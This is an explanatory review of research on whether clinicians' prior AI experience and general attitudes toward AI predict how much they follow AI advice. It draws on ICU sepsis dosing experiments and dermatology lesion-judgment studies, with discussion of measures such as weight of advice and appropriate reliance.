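# How clinicians' prior experience with AI and attitudes toward it affect whether they follow AI advice

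## What attitudes, experience and uptake mean, and how they are measured

Clinical decision support systems are programs that give doctors and nurses advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a drug dose or a warning that the patient is getting worse. In many newer systems, the advice comes from artificial intelligence (AI), typically a model trained on earlier patients' records. The clinician remains responsible for the decision and may follow all, some or none of the advice. Clinicians differ a good deal in how much they follow, even when the patient and the advice are the same.

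*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an experiment with 24 intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system. Each reviewed the same four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and for three of the patients also saw an AI recommendation about intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Two participants were attending physicians, the most senior grade, with more than ten years each in intensive care. One read a recommendation to start a vasopressor and give a little fluid, reasoned that the patient was probably losing fluid because of high blood sugar, and rejected both parts. The other looked at a chart that ranked treatments by the AI's score and concluded, "I'm gonna have to go with that." Of the 24 clinicians, seven never let the AI influence a decision, two took at least some of its advice every time, and fifteen fell in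 between, most of them accepting one part of a recommendation and not another.

Nobody could say which physician was right, because the researchers had deliberately picked moments when the AI's advice departed from common practice and no known best treatment existed to check it against. But seniority clearly does not explain why the two physicians differed. Their earlier experience with AI, at home or at work, and their general attitude toward it might. This was long a matter of opinion. *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals* (Knop, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on clinicians working with AI and found articles arguing that technological experience and personality matter, but no study that had tested it.

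### What clinicians bring with them

"Experience with AI" can mean using a chatbot for personal tasks, using AI at work to draft visit notes but not to recommend treatments, or using the specific tool being studied. Only doctors who have used that tool have had a chance to learn when it tends to go wrong.

Good surveys distinguish between different kinds of experience with AI. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked physicians how often they use AI in private life and, separately, which of 17 kinds of AI they have built into their practice. In *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system*, Choudhury (2022) studied only one tool, a calculator that recommends how many units of red blood cells to transfuse, so the survey opened with a screening question on whether the respondent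 had ever used it.

Knowledge of AI is different from experience with it, since a doctor may use chatbots heavily without knowing how they work, or understand them well and never use one. The American Medical Association's survey did not measure knowledge directly, but it did cover training. Of the respondents, 73% had received some training, but only 11% of those had received a lot from any source. Training is a rough proxy for knowledge because attending a course does not show what someone remembers. A short test would measure knowledge more directly than training or a self-rating.

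*An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines an attitude as a lasting tendency to judge something more or less favourably, made up of beliefs, feelings and inclinations to act. One common questionnaire, the Attitude Toward Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), has five statements. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* lists them: two express acceptance (trust in AI, and the belief that it will benefit humankind) and three express fear (of AI itself, of the destruction of humankind and of job losses). The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 12 positive and 8 negative items. Its developers advise against combining the positive and negative items into a single score, according to *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. That makes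 sense, because a person can find AI very useful and still worry about it.

Propensity to trust technology is a stable tendency to trust technical systems before knowing a particular one, so it is broader than any view of AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) treats it as a fixed trait and measures it with six statements about technology in general.

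| Possible predictor | Typical question or statement | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use of AI | How often do you use AI outside work? (never to daily) | American Medical Association |
| Professional use | Which of these 17 uses of AI are part of your practice? | American Medical Association |
| Use of the specific tool | Have you ever used this transfusion calculator? | Choudhury |
| AI knowledge (through training) | How much AI training have you had from each of these sources? | American Medical Association |
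| General attitude toward AI | "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind" (ATAI) | *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* |
| Propensity to trust technology | "Technology is reliable" | Küper |

*The questions on use and training appear in shortened form; the two statements in quotation marks are verbatim.*

None of the five ATAI statements mentions medicine, which is a weakness for studying clinicians because people's views of AI can vary with the setting. Gnambs and colleagues cite earlier research in which respondents liked robots in the workplace better than robots in healthcare. Their own questionnaire includes three items with the words "in medicine and healthcare" added, so that researchers can score that domain separately. They also count ATAI among the scales with poor reliability, meaning that people's answers to its items are not consistent enough with each other to give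 a steady score. However, *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* reports better reliability, with a value of 0.77 for both halves of the scale, where 1 is perfect consistency.

Another problem is that measures of attitude and trust can overlap. One ATAI item is "I trust artificial intelligence", so if a researcher correlates ATAI scores with trust in a particular diagnostic tool, part of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

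### Intention, trust, uptake and performance

Researchers might want to predict whether clinicians intend to use a tool, whether they say they trust it, what they do with its advice, or whether their decisions improve. Questionnaires can measure intention and stated trust. A typical trust item, from Küper's study, is "I believe in the system". Uptake is behaviour, such as moving a dose toward the recommendation, switching a diagnosis or answering an alert. Performance means accuracy or patient outcomes, and researchers usually report it as the treatment effect of AI, which is the change in a clinician's performance when AI assistance is added.

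These four measures can quite easily diverge. In the intensive care experiment, adding a chart of the patient features behind the AI's advice raised clinicians' ratings of its usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with advice in plain text, but they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time whichever display they saw. Stated trust predicts behaviour only slightly better. In Küper's experiment with dermatologists, it accounted for about 6% of the variation in how far they moved toward the advice.

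Choudhury's survey shows how an effect shrinks along such a chain. The 119 users of the transfusion calculator who completed it had a fairly good opinion of AI, and on average they disagreed that the calculator put patients at risk. Choudhury estimated that a better general view of AI went with lower perceived risk (a standardised coefficient of −0.23) and that higher perceived risk went with a weaker intention to use the calculator (−0.34). To get the effect of general view on intention along this path, one multiplies the two:

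(−0.23) × (−0.34) ≈ 0.08

So a clinician whose view of AI is one standard deviation better than average would have an intention only 0.08 standard deviations stronger by this route. Intention also does not always lead to behaviour. If, purely for illustration, intention affected uptake with a coefficient of 0.3 and uptake affected performance with another 0.3, the effect of attitude on performance would be about 0.007, which no study of ordinary size could detect. Earlier research that Choudhury cites found that clinicians accepted about 49% of this calculator's recommendations. That figure comes from a different group, so it does not show that the survey's respondents failed to act on their opinions, but it suggests that clinicians can still reject about half of a well-liked tool's recommendations.

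More uptake does not always improve performance. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 70. If the doctor follows every recommendation, they will be right in 80. If they follow only half, the result depends on which half, and can be well above 80 or below 70. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong, while overreliance means following it when it is wrong. An enthusiastic attitude toward AI could plausibly make doctors more likely to follow both correct and incorrect advice, in which case it would predict uptake but not accuracy.

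### Weight of advice

When a judgment is a number, researchers often measure uptake as the weight of advice. The clinician gives a first estimate, sees the AI's advice and gives a final estimate. Then:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's chance of having an infection at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and then revises the estimate to 50%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/40 = 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor did not move, 1 means the doctor adopted the AI's estimate, and a negative value means the doctor moved away from it.

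The measure is more sensitive than a count of changed decisions, so it also picks up shifts that make no difference to the patient. If the doctor in the example starts antibiotics only above 60%, a weight of 0.25 does not change the treatment. The formula can also give misleadingly large scores when the first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 78%, sees 80% and ends at 82% scores 2, although the estimate moved only four points. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and there is no score, although the agreement may have made the doctor more confident. Küper dealt with extreme values by cutting the scale off at −1 and 1. The formula does not take into account whether the advice was good, so it measures uptake and not appropriate reliance.

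It also requires a first estimate, which clinicians in ordinary work rarely write down before looking at the screen. Without one, a researcher can compare people who saw the advice with people who did not. Agreement alone can overstate the AI's influence. In the intensive care experiment, clinicians who saw the recommendation agreed with it 42% of the time, but those who had not seen it chose the same treatment 33% of the time. The AI therefore accounts for about nine percentage points of the agreement at most.

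### Reasons to expect a link, and a reason for doubt

John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their definition is the usual starting point, and Küper adopts it. Reliance is the behaviour that follows from trust. People tend to use systems they trust highly and reject those they trust little. If earlier experience and general attitudes affect trust, they should also affect uptake.

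In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir describe three possible sources of trust. *Dispositional trust* is the trust a person brings to any automated system, and propensity to trust technology is a measure of it. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances such as workload, task difficulty or the person's confidence at that moment. *Learned trust* comes from experience, including what someone already knows or has heard about a system and how they have seen it perform.

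The intensive care sessions contain examples of the last two. One attending physician, unsure about a patient with slightly low blood pressure, was content to do what the AI recommended, then flatly dismissed its vasopressor dose for another patient in the same session. Another physician spoke of "rapidly losing faith" in the system when it recommended starting vasopressors in a patient whose blood pressure was not low. A fixed trait cannot explain why one person accepts and rejects advice within the hour. At best it can predict how often someone accepts advice over many decisions, and its influence probably fades as the clinician sees more of the tool.

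Technology acceptance models give a second reason to expect a link. The original technology acceptance model explains use by whether people believe a system is useful and easy to use. A later version, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, adds social influence and practical conditions such as support. Someone who has found other AI tools useful might well expect the next one to be useful too. Knop and colleagues doubt that these models apply well to AI, because they were developed around systems that behaved the same way every time, whereas an AI system may change as it learns. The models also deal much more with whether a person takes up a tool at all than with whether a doctor who already has it on the screen accepts its advice on a given patient.

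The main reason for doubt comes from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, whose work is part of the basis for acceptance models. They also asked why attitudes so often fail to predict behaviour, and concluded that an attitude predicts an act well only when the two match in specificity. Under this principle, now called the principle of compatibility, a question about attitudes should cover the same target, action, context and time as the act. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, women's attitudes toward birth control in general correlated only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitudes toward using the pill during those two years correlated 0.57.

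By this standard, ATAI is a poor match for a dosing decision. Whether AI will destroy humankind has little bearing on whether a patient should get a vasopressor now, and a doctor could agree that AI will eliminate many jobs precisely because it gives such good advice. A question about AI in healthcare would match better, and a question about following a specific tool's dosing advice would match better still. But clinicians who have never seen the tool cannot give much of an answer to that last question, and those who have seen it are close to describing their own behaviour. Researchers who want to predict behaviour before clinicians encounter a tool therefore have to accept some mismatch and should expect modest correlations.

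### How many clinicians now use AI

Physicians' experience with AI has changed very fast. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, a press release on its 2026 survey, reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The survey report supports a slightly lower figure: in January and February 2026, 72% of physicians named at least one use of AI in their practice, and another 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The rise from 38% to 72% is still steep, though the 2026 survey listed a few more possible uses. Most of this use is not for diagnosis; 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

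Later figures are consistent with this. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. The survey was by Doximity, a professional network for physicians that offers its own AI tools. Usage records, unlike surveys, don't depend on memory. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of their queries concerned clinical decisions. However, these clinicians chose to ask the AI, which is a different experience from receiving unrequested advice that contradicts them.

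The question "Have you used AI?" is therefore much less useful than it was. In the American Medical Association's survey, only 12% of physicians never used AI in their private lives, so a study of 100 such physicians would compare 12 people with 88. It would need about 2.4 times as many participants to estimate the difference between the groups as precisely as a study with an even split. The remaining non-users may also be unusual in other ways, such as their age or a settled dislike of technology, so a difference between the groups might have little to do with experience. The users also differ in how much they use AI, since "yes" covers both the 35% who use it daily and the 12% who use it about once a month.

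Asking how often people use AI recovers some of this information. Asking about a particular kind of use recovers more, because answers to that question still vary. For example, 17% of physicians had AI assisting diagnosis in their practice, and 119 of the 273 respondents to Choudhury's survey had used the transfusion calculator and completed the questions about it.

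## Intensive care doctors choosing drug doses with AI suggestions

Drug doses suit research on AI advice because they are numbers, which lets researchers detect a small move toward the advice as well as full acceptance. Doctors can also choose very different doses for sepsis. A patient usually needs intravenous fluid to increase blood volume, and often a vasopressor such as noradrenaline to narrow the blood vessels. Too little can deprive the organs of blood, while too much fluid can build up in the lungs. Despite decades of research, nobody knows the best combination for a particular patient.

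Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured 86 intensive care doctors' attitudes toward AI, then asked them to set fluid and vasopressor doses for a series of patients on a computer. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a program trained on records of 17,083 sepsis patients from Boston hospitals. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 groups of similar patients. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from rewards and penalties, to estimate which combination of doses gives patients in that group the best chance of survival. These estimates come entirely from patients whose doctors were not following the program, so they cannot show what would happen if doctors did. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, which used a retrained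 version of the program, notes that its recommendations often depart from doctors' best understanding of sepsis.

### How far the advice moved the doses

Each doctor saw 16 patients. The first four were practice and were the same for everyone. The researchers spread the other 12 across four conditions. In the first, the doctor saw only the patient's data. In the second, the doctor also saw a plot of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. In the third, the doctor saw the patient's data and the AI's two suggested doses. The fourth added an explanation, which listed the five patient features that best accounted for the program's choice of group. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses chosen for that patient with and without advice.

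Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion gave fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who had no advice about the same patient. For vasopressors, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, about a tenth of what the researchers count as a large dose. Both differences were statistically significant. They were almost the same when doctors also saw the explanation (85 ml and 0.05 micrograms). Doctors who saw their peers' doses differed from the no-advice group by 70 ml and 0.04 micrograms, but these differences were not significant.

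The 90 ml shift is significant and the 70 ml shift is far from significant (p = 0.872), probably in part because the averages ignore direction. Two groups of doctors will never prescribe exactly the same doses, and any difference between them counts as a shift even if the advice had no effect. The AI's real effect on fluid is therefore probably smaller than 90 ml an hour. The vasopressor result is also a little uncertain. *Impact of XAI dose suggestions on the prescriptions of ICU doctors* (Nagendran, Gordon and Faisal, 2022), an earlier analysis of 85 doctors presented at a conference, found a significant shift for fluid only.

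### Enthusiasm for AI and distance from its dose

Before the experiment, the doctors rated their agreement with four statements intended to measure enthusiasm for AI. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine each doctor's answers into a single attitude score. This score was the weighted sum of the answers that varied most from doctor to doctor, and it accounted for 69% of the variance in the four answers.

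If all four answers correlated equally, the 69% share would imply a correlation of about 0.59 between any two of them, because (1 + 3 × 0.59) / 4 ≈ 0.69. The reliability of the four-item score would then be about 0.85, somewhat better than the 0.77 reported for each half of the ATAI questionnaire, so inconsistent answers are unlikely to explain a weak result. But a consistent score can still be a poor match for the behaviour, and enthusiasm for AI is very different from a view about this program's noradrenaline doses. The score also measures attitude, not experience, and Nagendran and colleagues report no separate result for how much the doctors used AI at home or at work.

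The researchers measured uptake by the difference between the dose a doctor chose and the dose the AI suggested, with a smaller difference meaning closer adherence. A negative correlation therefore means that doctors with higher scores tended to choose doses closer to the AI's suggestions.

| Doctor's characteristic | Drug | Correlation with distance from the AI's dose (r) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
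| Attitude toward AI | Fluid | −0.078 | 0.075 |
| Attitude toward AI | Vasopressor | −0.074 | 0.092 |
| Years of clinical experience | Fluid | 0.001 | 0.862 |
| Years of clinical experience | Vasopressor | −0.086 | 0.047 |

*The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were really none.*

Doctors who were more enthusiastic about AI ended up slightly closer to its suggested dose for both drugs, but attitude accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation in how far doctors' doses were from the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that there was "no correlation" between attitudes and AI-supported decisions, and suggest that experts may accept AI to a fairly uniform degree.

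The data rule out a strong link between attitude and distance but are compatible with a weak one or none, so "no correlation" is too strong a conclusion. Each doctor probably made six decisions with AI advice, or 516 in all. If those decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fluid correlation runs from about −0.16 to +0.01. It would be wider if the calculation accounted for only 86 doctors having made them.

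The result for years of experience and vasopressors has a p-value of 0.047, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the article describes it as not significant. The researchers did not correct for running several tests, and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 19% of the time. The correlation of −0.086 is hardly different from the two for attitude, so it would be inconsistent to count it as a finding and dismiss them. All three are weak hints at most, whichever side of 0.05 their p-values fall on.

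This also doesn't mean that all doctors followed the AI equally, since the four statements could have missed large differences between them. There is some sign of such differences. When a recommendation was higher than the doses doctors chose unaided, doses varied more among those who saw it. Some doctors may have raised their doses while others didn't, though higher doses also leave more room for disagreement.

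### Why closeness to the advice is a poor measure of influence

The doctors in this experiment did not choose a dose before seeing the advice. The researchers could therefore estimate the AI's average influence by comparing groups, but they could not tell how much the advice changed any one doctor's dose.

Suppose the AI suggests 200 ml an hour. One doctor would have given 210 ml anyway, ignores the screen and gives 210. Another would have given 500 ml, takes the advice seriously and gives 300. The first doctor ends 10 ml from the AI's dose and the second ends 100 ml from it, so by distance the first looks far more adherent. Yet the first doctor's weight of advice is 0, and the second's is 200/300, or about 0.67. For a doctor who moves part of the way toward the advice, the two measures are related as follows:

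final distance = (1 − weight of advice) × first distance

Clinicians often choose the same treatment as an AI without being influenced by it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* used four patient cases picked for the AI's unusual advice, yet in two of them, most of the attending physicians who had no AI advice chose the same treatment as the AI. Clinicians may also prefer advice that matches what they already think. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of intensive care doctors and nurses about the AI Clinician. A first-year doctor said that on a night shift its advice would be worth following only if it was sensible and agreed with the doctor's own view.

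The first distance can vary so much that it drowns out the influence. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded fluid doses from 19 intensive care doctors before they saw any advice. The doses lay on average 217 ml an hour from the group's mean for the same patient, with a standard deviation of 205 ml. Suppose, purely for illustration, that doctors in the 2023 experiment began at similar distances from the AI's dose, and that their weight of advice averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose too that enthusiasm correlated 0.2 with the weight of advice and not at all with the first distance. The final distance would then have a standard deviation of about 169 ml, and its correlation with enthusiasm would be:

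−0.2 × (0.3 × 217) / 169 ≈ −0.08

That is about what Nagendran and colleagues found. It shows that a modest link between attitude and influence could look like almost nothing when the outcome is the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's. It does not show that the true correlation was 0.2, because a correlation of −0.08 could also arise by chance, or if enthusiasts already happened to prescribe like the AI before they saw its advice.

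A partial check would be to compare doctors' doses with the AI's dose for patients where the doctors saw no advice. If enthusiasts were just as close to the AI's dose for these patients, their closeness in the other conditions would not be the result of following advice.

### Doses before and after the advice

The same research group then ran an experiment that did record the doses doctors chose before seeing the AI's advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor examined the mannequin, set both doses, saw an AI recommendation and set the doses again. The eye-tracking paper covers the 19 doctors whose gaze the equipment could record.

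The AI was fictional, and the researchers wrote its recommendations. Four were safe and two were deliberately unsafe, such as sharply raising the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe so that every doctor could build some trust in the system. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past data but had not yet been tested on new patients.

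Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. When asked to imagine that the AI was about to give its doses automatically, they said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a difference of 54 percentage points. (The article's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, which includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion.) Seniority made much less difference. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care would have stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, and more experienced doctors 83%. But junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors. A study that recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected the advice would miss this difference.

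The vasopressor results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Among the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking paper, final doses differed from the AI's dose by 0.30 micrograms when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. By that measure, doctors followed unsafe advice much less. But across all 38 doctors, the average dose moved by 0.08 micrograms after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, which makes the unsafe advice look more influential. Both differences arise largely because the unsafe doses were so extreme. The weight of advice, which adjusts for how far the advice is from the doctor's initial dose, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

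This experiment could therefore have given a better test of whether attitude predicts uptake. The questionnaire asked about earlier experience with AI and about AI's benefits and problems. The public registration, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, lists a planned comparison of doctors with positive and negative attitudes toward AI, but the 2025 article gives no result for attitude.

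Festor and colleagues report in one sentence, without figures, that experience with AI had no effect on the main outcomes. The only kind of experience they describe is involvement in AI research, which 21% of the doctors had, or about eight people. That is different from everyday use, and arguably closer to knowledge of AI. If this was the measure they analysed, a doctor who used AI every day but had never been involved in AI research would have counted as inexperienced. The sample was also small. The eight doctors saw 16 unsafe recommendations between them, and the other 30 saw 60. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the difference in how often the two groups stopped unsafe recommendations would be about 21 percentage points either way. Experienced doctors could therefore have been considerably better or worse at catching unsafe advice without the study detecting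 it.

### Rated usefulness and measured influence

Because the weight of advice is hard to collect, researchers often ask clinicians how useful they found the AI. In the 2023 experiment, those ratings predicted behaviour poorly. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who rated them higher did not end up closer to the AI's dose when they saw an explanation. Some commented that the features listed made little physiological sense. The doctors were also unenthusiastic about using such a system for sepsis, with average ratings of 2.55 among those in training and 2.16 among seniors, although the AI's suggestions had just shifted the group's doses.

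The lack of correlation is weak evidence by itself because it relies on the same distance measure as the attitude result. The comparison between conditions is more convincing because it does not depend on any one doctor's starting point. In that comparison, a suggestion with an explanation had no more effect than a suggestion alone. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* found a similar gap, with explanations raising ratings but not agreement.

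The simulation also measured how much doctors looked at the explanations. Doctors there liked the explanations much better, rating them 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but those who rated a type of explanation highly did not look at it more. With 19 doctors, the simulation could have detected only a strong correlation. Looking is also an imperfect sign of use, because a doctor can take in a bar chart at a glance but may need much longer to read a paragraph.

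These results matter for research on attitudes because clinicians who are enthusiastic about AI may well rate any AI tool more highly. If ratings do not match behaviour, a correlation between enthusiasm and rated usefulness is not evidence that enthusiasts follow the advice more.

### Following part of a recommendation

General attitudes may predict so little partly because doctors seldom accept or reject a recommendation as a whole. Among the clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* who neither always ignored the AI nor always relied on it, some did accept or override each recommendation as a whole. The rest negotiated, weighing the fluid and the vasopressor separately and following, adjusting or delaying each one. The nurses whom Micocci and colleagues interviewed did much the same. One partly agreed with the AI's vasopressor dose but rejected its fluid recommendation because the patient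 might already have had too much.

A doctor who negotiates will choose a dose close to the AI's suggestion for one drug and far from it for the other, and which drug is which may change with the next patient. A stable attitude toward AI cannot explain that change. It could still affect which pattern a doctor follows, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* was not designed to test this, and 24 people would be too few to do so.

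## Dermatologists judging skin lesions with AI advice

In an online experiment in the summer of 2023, Küper recorded 223 dermatologists' answers before they saw the AI's advice. This made it possible to measure how far each doctor moved toward the AI, which the 2023 dosing experiment could not do because its participants did not record a dose before seeing the suggestion. Küper also measured several stable dispositions that might explain who follows advice. A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, which is fairly weak. Most participants were recruited through a single email to members of the Professional Association of German Dermatologists, and none were paid. Participants had worked in dermatology for 15.5 years on average.

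Each dermatologist saw 24 images of skin lesions and rated each one on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The AI's answer then appeared next to their own, and they could move the slider again. Küper told participants at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. It was a simulation that gave 19 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and participants learned which were wrong only after they had finished. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) had already given 37 dermatologists a very similar task in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*

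### Two scores for appropriate reliance

Since agreement with an AI does not prove that it had any influence, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide once alone and once with the advice. They set aside every case in which the first decision already matched the advice, since nobody can tell there whom the person relied on. The disagreements that remain give two scores:

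relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the ideal as 1 on both scores. Someone who always follows the AI gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second, and someone who never does gets the reverse, so neither score means much alone.

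Küper's 223 dermatologists made 5,352 judgments:

| First answer | AI advice | Judgments | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 139/1,384, or 10%, and relative self-reliance was 487/569, or 86%. Küper's table labels the 139 corrected answers "beneficial overreliance", a confusing term because good advice should lead to such corrections. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) matches it to the plainer label "correct AI reliance".

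### Good advice that changed nothing

The dermatologists almost ignored the AI. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, about 15 times as often as they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice (82 times). Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although the AI was right in 79% of cases. If they had made neither kind of error, their accuracy would have reached 90%.

Other groups follow correct AI advice more often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, two from dermatologists and most of the rest from laypeople. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if the answer was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

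A low rate of acceptance can mean that people are unwilling to take advice at all, or that they cannot tell when it is right. Berger and colleagues separate these with signal detection theory, which compares how often people follow right advice (hits) with how often they follow wrong advice (false alarms). The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. The ability to discriminate is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where 0 means no ability. The response bias is c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)], where a positive value means a tendency to reject advice. Küper's dermatologists followed right advice in 10.0% of disagreements and wrong advice in 14.4%, which gives:

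d′ = −1.28 − (−1.06) ≈ −0.2

c = −½ × (−1.28 − 1.06) ≈ 1.2

The averages from Berger and colleagues give about 0.4 and 0.6. By these figures, the dermatologists were much more reluctant to take advice and no better than chance at picking the right advice.

The first of those conclusions is safer than the second. Küper counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong, whether the lesion was malignant or benign. If the AI rates a malignant lesion 80 and a dermatologist moves from 45 to 58, the dermatologist has moved more than a third of the way to the advice but is counted as keeping a wrong answer. If the AI wrongly rates the lesion 20, a dermatologist who moves from 65 to 58 has moved less than a sixth of the way but is counted as giving up a right answer. This rule lowers both scores, so the dermatologists probably used good advice somewhat more, and resisted bad advice somewhat better, than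 the scores of 10% and 86% suggest.

The five lesions that the AI got wrong also seem to have been hard. Küper chose them at random, but dermatologists' first answers were right only 51% of the time, compared with 67% on the other lesions. A dermatologist who is right about a hard lesion is probably less sure of the answer and more easily persuaded to change it. As evidence that dermatologists could tell good advice from bad, Küper reports a slightly higher weight of advice when the AI was right. However, that average covers all 24 lesions, including the 64% of judgments in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong.

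Low trust in AI is common among dermatologists elsewhere. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey in Australia, 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. When asked how accurate such tools are, 41% felt they had too little experience with AI to judge. Willingness to follow AI advice may also depend on what the AI recommends. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if an AI called it malignant, but 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a lesion they thought suspicious if an AI called it benign. This difference is sensible because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but Küper's two scores count changes in both directions equally.

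### Which dermatologists followed the advice

Küper tested whether each of five characteristics affected reliance through trust in this particular AI. Two of them, affinity for technology interaction (a liking for getting to know technical systems) and control beliefs (a person's sense of being able to master them), measured expertise with technology. Another, need for cognition, is the enjoyment of hard thinking.

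| Characteristic | Effect on relative AI reliance through trust | Effect on relative self-reliance through trust |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.025 (0.009 to 0.044) | −0.030 (−0.056 to −0.007) |
| Years in dermatology | −0.001 (−0.002 to −0.001) | 0.001 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Affinity for technology | 0.003 (−0.004 to 0.010) | −0.004 (−0.014 to 0.005) |
| Control beliefs | 0.002 (−0.006 to 0.012) | −0.003 (−0.016 to 0.008) |
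| Need for cognition | −0.003 (−0.014 to 0.006) | 0.004 (−0.009 to 0.019) |

*Each figure is the change that goes with one more point on the questionnaire, or one more year. Brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.*

Propensity to trust technology also had an indirect effect of 0.024 on the weight of advice (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.042). If a dermatologist starts at 30 on the slider and the AI's advice is 80, one more point on the five-point propensity scale is associated with moving 1.2 slider points further toward the advice. That would hardly ever change a diagnosis, but the effect is less trivial relative to the average weight of advice, which was only about 0.1.

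The two measures of technology expertise are the closest to measuring everyday familiarity, and neither predicted any outcome. The estimates for overall reliance were slightly negative, at −0.013 for affinity (p = 0.37) and −0.026 for control beliefs (p = 0.20). These p-values imply confidence intervals of roughly −0.04 to 0.02 and −0.07 to 0.01, so a positive effect as large as the one for propensity to trust is unlikely. However, a dermatologist can like technology without having used AI, and Küper did not ask about use.

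Expertise in the task may make these measures irrelevant. In an earlier experiment by Küper and Nicole Krämer, affinity for technology and control beliefs did matter when laypeople sorted paintings into art periods with AI advice. The laypeople also trusted the AI more than the dermatologists did and corrected more of their wrong answers. People who know little about paintings have little to rely on except their view of the AI, whereas dermatologists can assess the lesion themselves.

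Dermatologists with more years of experience trusted the AI less and relied on it less. The effect of one year of experience on reliance through trust is tiny, but the effect of 20 years is about as large as that of one point of propensity. Experienced dermatologists were also more confident in their first answers, although they were no more accurate. With the AI, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more than five years in the field and from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with five years or less, so the experienced group's greater caution made no noticeable difference to their accuracy.

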